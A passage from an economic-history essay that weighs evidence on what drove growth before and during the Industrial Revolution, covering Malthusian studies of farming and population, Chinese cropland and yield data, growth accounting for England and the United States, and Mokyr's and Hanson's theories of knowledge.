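They took population from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and income per person from Maddison. They measured the quality of a country's land by combining the share that is arable with an index of soil and temperature. As a stand-in for technology, they used the number of years since most people in the country began to live by farming, because societies that started earlier had longer to develop later technologies such as writing, metalworking and wheeled transport. In the year 1000, countries where people had farmed for 10% longer did score about 4% higher on simple scales of communication and transport.

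Early farming may not itself have caused larger populations later, because whatever led some people to farm early might also have made their descendants numerous. Ashraf and Galor therefore used an instrument, a variable that affected when farming began but that people could not have influenced. They chose the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that were suitable for domestication. This instrument works only if those species affected later population solely by making farming start earlier. That is plausible because by the year 1 crops had spread far beyond their places of origin, often to better soil.

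The table shows how much higher density or income was, on average, where people had farmed for 1% longer.

| Year | Density, all countries | Density, using wild species as the instrument | Density, countries with income figures | Income, same countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93% | 3.46% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 1.48% | 2.93% | 0.83% | 0.07% |
| 1500 | 1.09% | 2.08% | 1.34% | 0.16% |

According to the estimates in the last two columns, a country that had farmed twice as long as another would have had about 2.5 times the population density in 1500, but only 12% more income per person. Similarly, where land was 1% better, density in 1500 was 0.58% higher and income per person was 0.04% higher.

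Migration could produce the same pattern. If people moved to wherever techniques were best until wages were equal everywhere, advanced regions would be more crowded but no richer. But then progress in one region should raise incomes in all of them. Ashraf and Galor found that countries whose technology had advanced most between 1000 BC and the year 1 gained the most people over the next thousand years, while incomes did not rise in those countries or in general. This favors the Malthusian explanation over migration, if the income figures are right.

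Those income figures are the weakest part of the study. They cover only 26 to 31 countries, too few to measure a small effect precisely. The true effect on income in 1500 could be nearly three times the estimate, which would make it about a third of the effect on density. Maddison also guessed many of the numbers and set several at or near $400 a year, roughly the income of a society where almost everyone lives at bare subsistence. If he assumed that early societies were all about equally poor, a test using his figures would find that technology made no difference to income. When Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries that shared the same income figure, the effects stayed small, but this adjustment doesn't reduce the influence of guesses that differ between countries.

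Guinnane pointed out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from its type of economy, so the density figures may have the opposite bias. Still, newer income estimates don't suggest that an early start in farming made people rich. They put income in Holland in 1500 at least 70% above that in China, where farming is older.

The study is good evidence that better techniques and better land led to larger populations in farming societies. It is much weaker evidence about where the techniques came from. The number of years since farming began measures how long a society had to accumulate anything, including cleared fields, herds, irrigation ditches and better-adapted crops. Ashraf and Galor follow Diamond in thinking that farmers' surplus food supported specialists who developed writing and science, but their results would look much the same if the number of inventors had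 mattered more, as Kremer believes. The estimates that use wild species also trace differences in population density back to which species a region happened to have. Hanson could reply that domesticating those species was itself innovation, but the comparison cannot show how much people's innovations contributed.

Density was also higher near the largest cities of 1500, such as Cairo, Peking and Tenochtitlan. A country twice as far from the nearest of these cities had about 12% fewer people per square kilometre. Ashraf and Galor see this as a sign that techniques and trade spread from them. But they chose the cities for their size, and big cities tend to grow in crowded regions.

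### More land or better harvests

Comparing countries at one date cannot show how a single country's output grew. China's tax and land records can be used to check parts of Garfinkel's list of what drove growth in the farming era, including cleared land, new crops and draught animals. China had about 160 million people in 1600, nearly 30% of the world's population.

*China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2017) estimates China's farm output by multiplying cropland area by average yield. Between 980 and 1840, cropland grew 4.8-fold and yields grew 1.6-fold, so output grew 7.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of land and yields add up to 100%, extra land accounts for 77% of the growth.

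Some of that land came from conquest, because each of the three dynasties in the study ruled more territory than the one before. But Broadberry and colleagues hold the borders fixed within each dynasty, and land still accounts for most of the growth. The table combines their yields with cropland growth rates from Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*. For the Song, it assumes that all crops other than rice yielded as much as wheat.

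| Dynasty | Cropland growth per year | Yield growth per year | Land's share of growth in farm output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Song, 980–1120 | 0.72% | 0.07% | about 90% |
| Ming, 1400–1620 | 0.31% | 0.07% | about 80% |
| Qing, 1690–1840 | 0.27% | 0.12% | about 70% |

The Song figures could be wrong by 25% for cropland and 15% for yields. Even if both errors exaggerated land's role, land would still account for about two-thirds of the growth from 980 to 1840.

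Higher yields need not mean better methods either. China's population grew 11-fold over these centuries, faster than its farmland, so by 1840 each hectare had about 2.3 times as many people to weed, manure and irrigate it. In Kremer's formula, with land's share of income at a third, the extra labour alone would have raised yields by 75%, which is more than they rose. If land's share is a half, as in DeLong's index, techniques improved by about 5% in 860 years. These calculations assume that new fields were as good as old ones. Farmers probably cleared the best land first, in which case they needed better methods just to keep the average yield from falling.

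Broadberry and Zhai find a similar result for the whole Chinese economy. They subtract the contributions of extra people, education, capital and land from the growth of output, and call the remainder total factor productivity. It grew by 0.13% a year under the Northern Song and fell by 0.18% a year under the Ming. However, they measure education by the number of book titles, which grew quickly under the Ming. Books also contain knowledge, and adding their contribution back turns the Ming decline into a gain of 0.09% a year.

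This method also counts extra people as an input, although in a Malthusian economy population grows because people have found a way to feed more people. A new rice variety that doubled the population would show up mostly as growth in labour. For the farming era, it therefore makes more sense to ask what allowed the population to grow. In China, the largest factor seems to have been more cropland.

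The same data fit Garfinkel's account of new crops less well. He cited American crops as a major source of Chinese growth, but maize and potatoes occupied less than 5% of China's cropland in 1850. Even if a field of them fed twice as many people as a field of other food crops, they would have fed only about a tenth of the population. He also mentioned the conversion of marshes into paddies. By the estimates that Broadberry and colleagues use, rice covered 60% of cropland in 1000 and 27% in 1850, so less than a fifth of the land added in between was for rice. Some of the other added land was probably in dry regions that the Song had never ruled.

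No count of draught animals goes back far enough. The historian Dwight Perkins saw little change in Chinese farm tools over these centuries and assumed that herds grew no faster than the population. Broadberry and Zhai assume that all capital, including animals, grew as fast as output. Given the weight they assign to capital, this assumption makes it account for a fifth of growth, however much capital actually grew. If Perkins was right, each farmer had no more animal power in 1840 than in 1400, and herds grew because there were more farmers.

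### Whether clearing land took knowledge

All farming depends on knowledge, but farmers can clear more land without new knowledge. A farmer's younger son can cut down the next stretch of forest and sow his father's wheat there.

In seventeenth-century China, civil war at the end of the Ming dynasty killed or displaced so many people that large areas of farmland went out of use. From 1644 the new Qing government lent settlers animals, seed and tools, and excused them from taxes for a time if they brought the fields back into use. People had farmed this land before, so the settlers needed labour and capital but no new techniques.

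The Dutch needed skill in managing water, as well as labour, to gain their new land. In the Middle Ages, settlers in the wet lowlands lived on mounds. They later built dykes around their fields and, as their skills improved, drained large areas, eventually using pumps driven by windmills. By the early sixteenth century, professional engineers ran the system and farming communities paid for it through taxes. Without a way to make neighbours pay, these skills would not have kept the land dry for long.

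Most clearance in China probably fell somewhere between these cases. Under the Song, better drainage and irrigation let farmers grow rice on more land in the south. Early-ripening Champa rice helped raise the yield of husked rice by 18%, from about 1.5 to 1.7 tonnes per hectare, while the population more than tripled. The new variety probably contributed more than this gain in yield, because it also changed where rice would grow and how often farmers could plant, but historians cannot separate those benefits from the effect of extra land in the records.

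Under the Song and the Ming, cropland grew almost as fast as population, as we would expect if farmers could usually find more land to clear with methods they already had. Under the Qing, population grew by 0.70% a year and cropland by only 0.27%. Yields then rose faster than before, as Boserup would expect when land becomes scarce. What farmers knew limited how much land they could use, but until they came near that limit, the rate of clearance seems to have depended on how many people were available to do the work.

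The same reasoning applies to herds. Domesticating cattle and learning to harness them required new knowledge. After that, a village that wanted more oxen needed fodder, pasture and several years, and one epidemic or passing army could wipe out the gains. This kind of growth came from using old knowledge more widely, so it supports the claim that knowledge made farming-era growth possible, but not that a steady flow of new ideas kept it going.

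### Temporary flowerings

Growth was slow on average, but some periods were much faster. In the Journal of World History (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone called these periods "efflorescences", when population, living standards, cities and techniques all advanced together. His examples include medieval Europe, Holland in its Golden Age and Qing China. None of them led directly to an industrial society.

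Northern Song China is another often-cited case. Its people smelted iron with coke, built large ocean-going ships and exported porcelain. By the 2017 estimates, income per person in 1990 dollars rose from $853 in 980 to $1,006 in 1020, then fell to $863 by 1120. Total output roughly tripled between 980 and 1120. This looks like a Malthusian economy in which population growth offset the income gains from a burst of progress.

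New techniques explain only part of the growth in output. Growth in total factor productivity accounts for about a sixth of it, and even that includes Smithian growth, because better use of existing techniques also raises productivity. Arab and Persian merchants, for example, bought Chinese porcelain in large quantities, partly because Islamic rules discouraged gold and silver tableware, and kilns multiplied near the southern ports. The iron industry was also much smaller than historians once thought. An influential estimate for 1078 was 150,000 tons, but a later one is 13,500, well under a kilogram per person. The region around the capital, Kaifeng, was probably the richest in the world at the time, and it had about 65% more cropland per person than the Chinese average, according to VoxChina. Its people could therefore have been richer than other Chinese without knowing more about farming.

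The income estimates are less secure than those for cropland. *China's GDP*, a critique of them, notes that many soldiers spent most of their time growing their own food. The estimates may therefore count their work twice, as both government service and farming. Broadberry and Guan (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, lowered the figures by an average of 13.8% for the Ming but only 2.6% for the Northern Song, so the Song rise and fall in income probably still holds.

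Dutch growth relied much less on land. Between the 1540s and the 1620s, output grew by 1.92% a year while farmland grew by 0.17%. Total factor productivity rose by 0.78% a year, or nearly 90% over the period. The Dutch had developed a fishing boat on which crews could gut, salt and barrel herring at sea, and a cargo ship with an unusually roomy hull. They also specialised in meat and dairy goods and imported much of their grain from the Baltic. The gains from ideas are hard to separate from the gains from trade, since this specialisation depended on cheap ships, which were worth building because of the trade they carried.

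Over the next forty years, Dutch productivity fell by almost a third. The Dutch had not lost a third of their knowledge, so this measure must depend heavily on something else. Lost trade could be one cause, but Broadberry and Zhai date the pressure from British and French trade restrictions to the middle of the century, after the decline had begun.

Incomes could also rise without any progress, so higher living standards alone don't show that a society was advancing. After the Black Death, survivors in Italy had more land and capital each, and income per person rose from $1,376 in 1348 to $1,668 in 1450. By 1600, when the population had recovered, it had fallen to $1,244. In the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, income per person rose by about a quarter between the 1620s and the 1690s, while population fell so far that total output shrank.

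Goldstone counts Qing China as a flowering, but Broadberry and colleagues find that income per person fell steeply from the 1690s, while the population nearly tripled. Total output still grew faster than under the Ming. Whether the eighteenth century was a success for China therefore depends largely on whether one measures total output or income per person.

Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, criticises Goldstone for treating two patterns as one. In Italy, Spain and China, incomes rose and then fell, leaving no lasting gain. In Britain and Holland after the Black Death, incomes rose and then mostly stayed near their new level until the next rise, and Japan followed a similar path from 1450. Goldstone had argued that societies usually kept the techniques and capital they gained in a flowering. Broadberry replies that if they had, incomes would have trended upwards through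 most of history, which they did not.

This reply is right about incomes but not necessarily about techniques. In a Malthusian economy, people can keep every technique and still lose the extra income it once brought. China's average income in 1600 was no higher than in 1120, even on the estimates before the downward revision. But by the 1620s its grain yields were about 15% higher than at the end of the Northern Song, and it had more cropland and more people. Chinese farming had not fallen back to where it started, despite conquest and a large fall in population in between. The gains were small, though, and some of the higher yield may have come from harder work.

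## Productivity accounts from medieval England to today

Economists use growth accounting, the method behind Broadberry and Zhai's productivity figures for China, to separate the effects of better techniques from those of harder work, extra land and extra equipment. Few countries have good enough records to do this before the nineteenth century, but economists have traced productivity in England back to 1250.

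### How the calculation works

With three inputs, the formula for growth in total factor productivity is:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth) − (land's share × land growth)

The shares are each input's fraction of total income, and they add up to 1. Economists use them as weights because they assume each input earns what it adds to output. If workers receive half of all income, 1% more labour should raise output by about 0.5% with the same land and equipment.

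Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, give these figures for Britain between 1830 and 1860, when output grew by 2.3% a year:

| Input | Growth per year | Share of income | Contribution (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.9% | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| Labour | 1.1% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Land | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The inputs account for 1.59 percentage points of annual growth, which leaves 0.71 for total factor productivity. That is less than a third of the growth in total output, but roughly two-thirds of the growth in output per worker, which was only about 1.1% a year. Better methods can therefore look like a minor driver of growth or the main one, depending on whether one is explaining total output or output per worker.

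### England from 1250 to 1870

Nobody has good figures for the amount of capital in medieval England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, therefore infer productivity from wages and population, which have better records. With land fixed, a growing population pushes wages down, so if they hold up anyway, something must have made workers more productive. In the simplest version of their model:

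ln W = constant + ln A − α ln L

W is the real wage, A is productivity and L is population. The exponent α measures how strongly extra people push wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. They find an α of 0.70, so each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%.

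This calculation has the same form as DeLong's index of ideas, except that the exponent comes from evidence. If population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%, compared with 41% on DeLong's index. English figures also avoid one problem with world figures, because settlers could not enlarge England's area.

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly the same as in 1300, so productivity could not have grown much in between. During the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together.

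Bouscasse and colleagues also built fuller versions of the model. The table shows how much productivity grew per decade in each.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and land only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which productivity takes about 350 years to double at the earlier rate and 140 at the later one. Adding capital lowers the estimates because better equipment accounts for part of the rise in wages. Letting land's importance fall has a much larger effect after 1810. A 1% increase in land would have raised output by about 0.54% before 1760, but only 0.29% by 1860. They attribute the change mainly to steam engines, which ran on coal instead of fodder or firewood. Once production depended less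 on land, population growth held wages down less, so it took less productivity growth to explain why wages rose.

A steam engine is a new technique, but in the last version of the model much of its effect appears as a change in the role of land. The fall from 16% to 5% therefore doesn't show that knowledge mattered less. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the choice of label depends on how detailed a model one wants. However, steam cannot be the whole reason land mattered less, because coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, when there were hardly any steam engines.

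The starting date of 1600 is somewhat uncertain. The simplest version gives a 60% probability that growth had begun by 1640 and a 73% probability that it had begun by 1680, though the fuller versions favor 1600 more strongly. Other wage and population figures lead to similar results, and allowing for people working more days a year raises the later growth rates only to 3% and 6% a decade.

Clark had earlier estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. Their result is more believable, partly because Allen separately estimated that farm productivity rose by 162% over the same period. Clark's best-known series also contained a mistake that made productivity appear to fall by more than a fifth in the 1540s. He has since corrected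 it.

### What a flat stretch of 350 years means

England's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge raised output steadily everywhere. In 1630, England's population and wages were back at their 1300 levels, so its total output must have been about the same too. At the pace of Hanson's farming mode, the English economy would have grown by about 30% in 350 years.

This is consistent with the claim that knowledge was the main driver of lasting growth, because England had no lasting growth until about the time its productivity began to rise. But an economy can grow for a long time without better techniques. England's output rose considerably between 1450 and 1600 as the population recovered from the plague, while productivity stayed flat.

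Someone who thinks knowledge was accumulating all along could reply that England had only about 1% of the world's people, and that knowledge may have grown elsewhere. Chinese farmers, for example, got higher yields in the 1620s than under the Northern Song. This is a fair defence of the claim about the world, but it doesn't explain why the English gained so little from other people's discoveries over three and a half centuries, given that any number of people can use the same idea at once.

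Plague is another possible explanation for the halt in productivity growth, but at best a partial one. On Kremer's theory, half as many people should have produced about half as many ideas, which would have slowed progress but not stopped it. Productivity was also no higher in the decades before the Black Death.

Progress before 1600 may have been too slow to detect. Kremer's data imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, a rate that would add only 15% over 350 years. Bouscasse and colleagues cannot rule this out, because their margin of error for the underlying growth rate runs from −1% to 1% a decade. They also estimate that random shocks typically raised or lowered productivity by about 3% a decade, with lasting effects. Over 35 decades, such shocks would typically add up to a change of about 18% in either direction, so a run of negative shocks could have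 cancelled out all the progress Kremer would expect. However, the English data are not evidence that this progress took place.

People may also have learned things that did little to raise the wages of unskilled builders, which the estimates depend on. Printing spread after 1450 and made books much cheaper, but labourers bought few books. If printing and literacy contributed to growth after 1600, knowledge can accumulate for generations before it shows up in productivity.

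The estimates also suggest that population growth eroded income gains very slowly. Doubling real incomes in England raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 to 354 years to recover half its losses, depending on whether the model allows for changes in the working year. Better techniques could therefore raise wages for centuries, which helps explain the long periods of prosperity in Song China and Holland.

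### A slower Industrial Revolution

For the period after 1700, economists can check the wage-based estimates against output figures. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts compares the standard estimates of the early 1980s with new ones based on better data.

| Period | Productivity growth per year, early 1980s estimates | Revised |
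|---|---|---|
| 1801–1830 | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| 1831–1860 (revised figure to 1856) | 0.8% | 0.46% |
| 1856–1873 | 1.4% | 1.34% |
| 1873–1913 | 0.5% | 0.68% |
| 1924–1937 | 0.6% | 0.90% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.1% | 2.44% |

The largest revision is for the early nineteenth century, the height of the Industrial Revolution. The old estimates used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output, and early measures of industrial production gave too much weight to cotton, which was growing unusually fast. Historians now think total output grew by 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830, not 2.7%. Productivity growth is estimated by subtracting the contribution of inputs from output growth, so any error in output growth causes an equal error in productivity growth.

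Even the revised figure depends on the choice of inputs. Crafts and Woltjer start from almost the same growth rates but get 0.37% for 1800 to 1830, about twice as much. They count land as a third input, which reduces the weight on labour and capital. Because land hardly grew, the inputs then explain less of the growth in output. Both figures agree fairly well with the wage-based estimate of 5% a decade. Crafts (2021) concludes in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that growth accelerated gradually instead of taking off.

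This happened despite the period's famous inventions because most of the economy had not yet adopted them. Between 1780 and 1860, the modernised industries produced 29% of Britain's output and 65% of its productivity growth, with cotton textiles alone contributing 26%. Domestic servants worked much as before. Steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, and between 1760 and 1830 they added just 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in many places. As engines improved, steam's contribution rose to 0.30 points a year between 1830 and 1870, and it peaked nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Productivity figures therefore reflect when an idea came into wide use, which may be long after someone first had it.

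### Ideas in American growth

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow published the most famous result in growth accounting. He attributed seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change and one-eighth to extra capital. This was strong support for the role of knowledge, because many economists had believed that investment was the key to growth.

Crafts and Woltjer think Solow picked an unusual period. Output per hour grew by 2.48 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, and extra capital contributed only 0.15 percentage points of that. Between 1948 and 1960, it contributed 1.04 points of the 3.28 percent annual growth. Solow also counted all the gains from workers' better education as technical change. Later researchers measured labour quality separately and found that it contributed more to growth than total factor productivity did between 1909 and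 1919.

Dale Jorgenson reversed Solow's result for the later twentieth century, attributing about 80% of growth in American output per hour to inputs and 20% to productivity. He weighted workers by their pay and equipment by what it would cost to rent, so a better-trained engineer or a faster computer counts as more input. His inputs therefore include much of what Solow called technical change. The same methods have made less difference elsewhere, lowering estimated productivity growth in Spain between 1850 and 2000 by at most half a percentage point a year.

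Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, divides up the roughly 2% a year by which American income per person has grown since the 1950s:

| Source of growth | Points per year |
|---|---|
| More capital relative to output | 0.0 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
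| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

New ideas (the last two rows) account for half of American growth. Education, which spreads existing knowledge, accounts for another quarter. If knowledge is defined broadly enough to include education, it accounts for about three-quarters of the total.

Jones calls this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. He is fairly sure about education, because Americans gained almost a year of schooling per decade for most of the twentieth century, and each year typically raises wages by 5% to 7%. The figure for better allocation is much less certain. It comes from an estimate of how much the economy gained as women and Black Americans faced less discrimination at work. A study of manufacturing, however, found that allocation had worsened there. Jones subtracts this figure before calculating the contribution of ideas, so if the figure is too low,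 ideas contributed less than he says. He and John Fernald made no such subtraction in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), and put the growth of ideas at 1.6% a year.

The split between research and population also depends on Jones's model of how people produce ideas, in which he assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raise productivity by a third of 1%. If the effect were half of 1%, population growth and the rising share of researchers would each contribute 0.5 points, and the total for ideas would still be 1 point.

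### Capital that grows because of ideas

Jones's zero for capital reflects his position in an old dispute about whether growth accounts overstate capital's contribution to growth. It doesn't mean that Americans could have done without new equipment.

Suppose new ideas raise productivity by 1% a year in a country that always invests the same fraction of its income. As people become richer, they buy more equipment, which raises output further. If capital's share of income is a third, output per worker eventually grows by 1.5% a year. A standard growth account attributes 1 point of this to productivity and 0.5 to capital, although growth would eventually stop without new ideas. Jones instead counts capital as a source of growth only if it grows faster than output, which it has not done in the United States for decades. With the same capital share, the standard formula would attribute about 0.7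 points of America's 2% annual growth to capital.

Jones's approach seems right for the United States. If capital's share is a third, doubling output per worker through capital alone would take eight times as much capital per worker, which would quadruple the ratio of capital to output. American incomes have doubled more than once since 1900 without any such rise in that ratio.

The case for capital is stronger in countries that were catching up. In Singapore between 1960 and 1990, output per hour grew by about 5% a year, of which extra capital contributed 3.34 points and total factor productivity 1.31. These estimates use a capital share of 0.35, which implies that capital per hour grew by about 9.5% a year, nearly twice as fast as output per hour. Singapore therefore added capital faster than productivity growth alone would explain. In Italy between 1950 and 1974, total factor productivity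 contributed more, at 3.93 of 6.71 points. Even in Singapore, though, the new equipment was much more advanced than the old, and other countries had developed most of the designs.

New machines are a more general problem for growth accounting, because people often have to buy new equipment to use a new idea. Of the 0.30 points that steam added to British growth between 1830 and 1870, 0.18 came from installing engines and other steam equipment. A standard account would list that 0.18 under capital and so miss most of steam's contribution.

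Causation could also run from capital to ideas, if people learn by building and using new machines. Crafts and Woltjer point out that growth accounting cannot settle this. It measures how much each input grew, so economists need other evidence to find out why.

### What else productivity contains

Growth accounts can also make knowledge look more important than it was, because total factor productivity includes every cause of growth that economists have not measured separately. British productivity fell by 0.29% a year between 2007 and 2016, and productivity in Italy and Spain declined for about two decades. Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation for these declines, as it is for the Dutch decline in the seventeenth century. Jones suggests that in Italy and Spain, workers and capital increasingly went where they produced less than they could have elsewhere.

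When a farm worker moves to an existing factory, productivity can rise even if nobody there learns anything new. After the Second World War, many Italians left farms, where they had produced little, for better-paid work in industry and services. These moves added about 1.4 percentage points a year to Italian growth, although some of this depended on new techniques in the factories.

In 2007 Michal Jerzmanowski tried to separate technology from how efficiently countries used it. He compared each country with the most productive ones that had similar amounts of capital per worker. In 1960, Italy's total factor productivity was 67% of the American level. Italy had access to technology 94% as good as America's, but was only 71% as efficient in using it. By this measure, inefficiency accounted for most of the gap. But part of that inefficiency could have been a lack of know-how, since running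 a factory well is also a skill.

Errors in measuring output can push productivity estimates in either direction, as the revisions for Britain show. New goods are especially hard to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with. If statisticians underestimate how much better a new product is, they also underestimate productivity growth.

These problems matter most for the English growth that began around 1600. It was slow enough, at 2% a decade, that better trade or institutions could account for much of it. Bouscasse and colleagues say their measure includes both, as well as the profits of colonial exploitation. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because international trade grew rapidly. We cannot tell from wages and population how much of the rise in productivity came from that trade and how much from new techniques.

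## Historical explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Productivity figures suggest that English workers began to produce more from about 1600, but they do not show why. Historians have proposed explanations based on knowledge, economic incentives, and political and social constraints. Mokyr attributes most growth before about 1750 to trade and better institutions, and argues that knowledge became increasingly important from then on.

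Mokyr (2025) gives the current version of this argument in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*. In the printed text of July 2026, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, he names four kinds of growth: growth from extra capital, Smithian growth, "Northian" growth from institutions that put resources to better use, and "Schumpeterian" growth from new technology, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

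Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, gives imperial Rome and the medieval cities of Italy and Flanders as examples of wealth based mainly on commerce. He puts growth before the Industrial Revolution at 0.15% to 0.20% a year, which doubles income in about 350 to 460 years. Afterwards it rose to at least 1.5%, which doubles income in about 46 years or less. Smithian growth, which comes from commerce, depended mostly on institutions, and Mokyr (2017) points out in *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought* that societies often reversed such gains.

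Trade and technology are hard to separate in practice. Merchants needed better ships, better knowledge of distant lands and weapons against pirates, so part of what they gained from trade came from new techniques. Mokyr accepts that such interactions make it impossible to divide growth neatly between the two. He also accepts that new crop rotations and better use of livestock raised farm productivity considerably between 800 and 1300. A historian who looked mainly at incomes could easily miss that gain, since most of it would have supported a larger population.

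### Why techniques used to stop improving

Every technique has what Mokyr calls an epistemic base, which is what people know about the natural processes it uses. At a minimum, they know that the technique works. The physician James Lind, for example, recommended citrus fruit against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C.

Mokyr compares this base to a fixed factor of production, such as a farmer's land. Tinkering with a technique that nobody understands brings smaller and smaller gains, as adding workers to the same field does. Better understanding also prevents wasted effort. Nineteenth-century chemists knew enough not to attempt alchemy, on which Isaac Newton had spent years.

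The knowledge behind a technique need not be correct. People drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and this helped even though the theory was wrong. Not everyone who uses a technique has to understand it, either. Doctors can prescribe aspirin without knowing its chemistry. Mokyr counts something as known to a society if any of its members knows it. Other people's ability to use that knowledge then depends on how easily they can find out that it exists, locate it, learn it and check that it is right.

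Knowledge became easier to obtain in Europe between about 1500 and 1800. Printing made books cheaper, and better roads and postal services carried letters and skilled workers faster. Scholars increasingly published their discoveries to build their reputations. Checking whether a claim was true remained difficult. For example, the Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that germs cause infection, but doctors had no evidence strong enough to transform the treatment of infectious disease until the last third of the nineteenth century.

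In his lecture, Mokyr describes how understanding and technique improve each other in a feedback loop. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump. Their work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. In early engines, steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into it. Instruments in turn helped science. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope of 1830 removed the distortions that had blurred bacteria and cells, which prepared the way for germ theory. Mokyr says science lets inventors make harder advances once they have made the easy ones.

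Steam is an awkward example because it added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. Mokyr agrees that few early industrial inventions came directly from science, and that science did not become decisive for production until after 1870. He wants to explain why invention continued. Europe had seen a wave of inventions in the fifteenth century, followed by a lull. He can imagine the same happening after 1800, leaving an economy based on cotton, wrought iron and stationary steam engines. Instead, inventors produced an automatic spinning machine in 1825 and a much better blast furnace in 1829, and further inventions followed.

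Mokyr's notion of useful knowledge is also much wider than science. In *Innovation as economic history*, a review of Mokyr's work, Nuvolari (2026) says the engineer John Smeaton exemplifies this notion, rather than James Watt. Smeaton built scale models of waterwheels and measured which designs performed best, without necessarily finding out why.

Defining the epistemic base this broadly makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If experiments like Smeaton's widen the base, almost any technique that kept improving must have had a wide one. Nobody can measure the base for, say, medieval ironworking independently of whether the technique improved. Mokyr himself calls his claims about what people could have known "provocative and perhaps even irresponsible". The argument about diminishing returns is persuasive for vaccines or electric motors, since it is hard to imagine anyone perfecting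 them by trial and error, but it is less clearly right about spinning machines.

### Why Europe

The theory also has to explain why Europeans came to know more. Mokyr's answer combines political division with intellectual unity. Europe had many competing states, so a thinker whose ideas offended one ruler could move or publish elsewhere. Scholars across the continent also exchanged letters and books and criticised one another's work in a network called the "Republic of Letters", which gave new ideas a large audience to judge them. Mokyr thinks politically united China offered thinkers fewer refuges.

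Mokyr particularly emphasizes the belief that people can improve their material lives, which he associates above all with the philosopher Francis Bacon. But he also says that Europeans came to believe in progress because they had seen so much of it. Between 1450 and 1550 they had learned to print, sailed around the world and improved their guns, mines and metals. The belief may thus have been partly a result of progress, and Mokyr claims only that it may have helped to overcome resistance to growth.

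### Networks of experts

Hanson suggests a simpler change in how innovations spread. In the farming era, seeds and tools spread mostly from place to place, through people who were not very specialised. Scientific societies and journals connected specialists in the same subject, so a chemist in Edinburgh could learn from one in Paris even if nobody living between them was interested in chemistry.

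His main evidence is the growth of scientific journals. Their number doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to around 1750 and about every 15 years after that, which means it grew about tenfold in the first century and a hundredfold in the next. The speed-up roughly coincides with the start of the Industrial Revolution, but journals could also have multiplied because printing became cheaper or because more people could afford to read them. Early science was mostly about planets, optics, magnetism and the classification of plants, so manufacturers can't have learned very much from the first journals.

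Hanson's explanation overlaps with Mokyr's because networks are one way for access costs to fall. The difference is that a network of experts could speed up progress even if its members exchanged only recipes. In a 2017 thesis that Nuvolari cites, Dowey counted scientific societies, mechanics' institutes, public libraries and similar places in each British county, and found that they were an important determinant of how much people invented there. This finding fits both explanations, but inventive towns may just have been more likely to found libraries.

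### Subscribers to the Encyclopédie

Economists used to think education had little to do with the Industrial Revolution. Nearly all Scandinavians could read by 1800 but stayed poor, while Britain had unremarkable schools. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) tested whether a small number of very knowledgeable people mattered more than the average level of schooling.

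Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) used a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge, to calculate the number of subscribers per person in almost 200 French cities. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster between 1750 and 1850, and the link was weaker before 1750. Literacy was unrelated to the number of subscribers. It was associated with higher incomes at any one date but did not predict growth.

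Rich people bought encyclopedias, so subscribers' wealth could have contributed more to growth than their knowledge. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that the number of noble families, which they used to measure wealth, predicted growth only in places that also had many subscribers. Total book sales did not predict growth.

Their best evidence comes from a survey of more than 14,000 French firms between 1839 and 1847. They used British patents to divide industries into innovative and traditional ones. In places with more subscribers, firms were much more productive in innovative industries but not in traditional ones. The result held after they controlled for differences between industries and between locations. Good roads or fertile land cannot easily explain it, because they should have helped all local firms.

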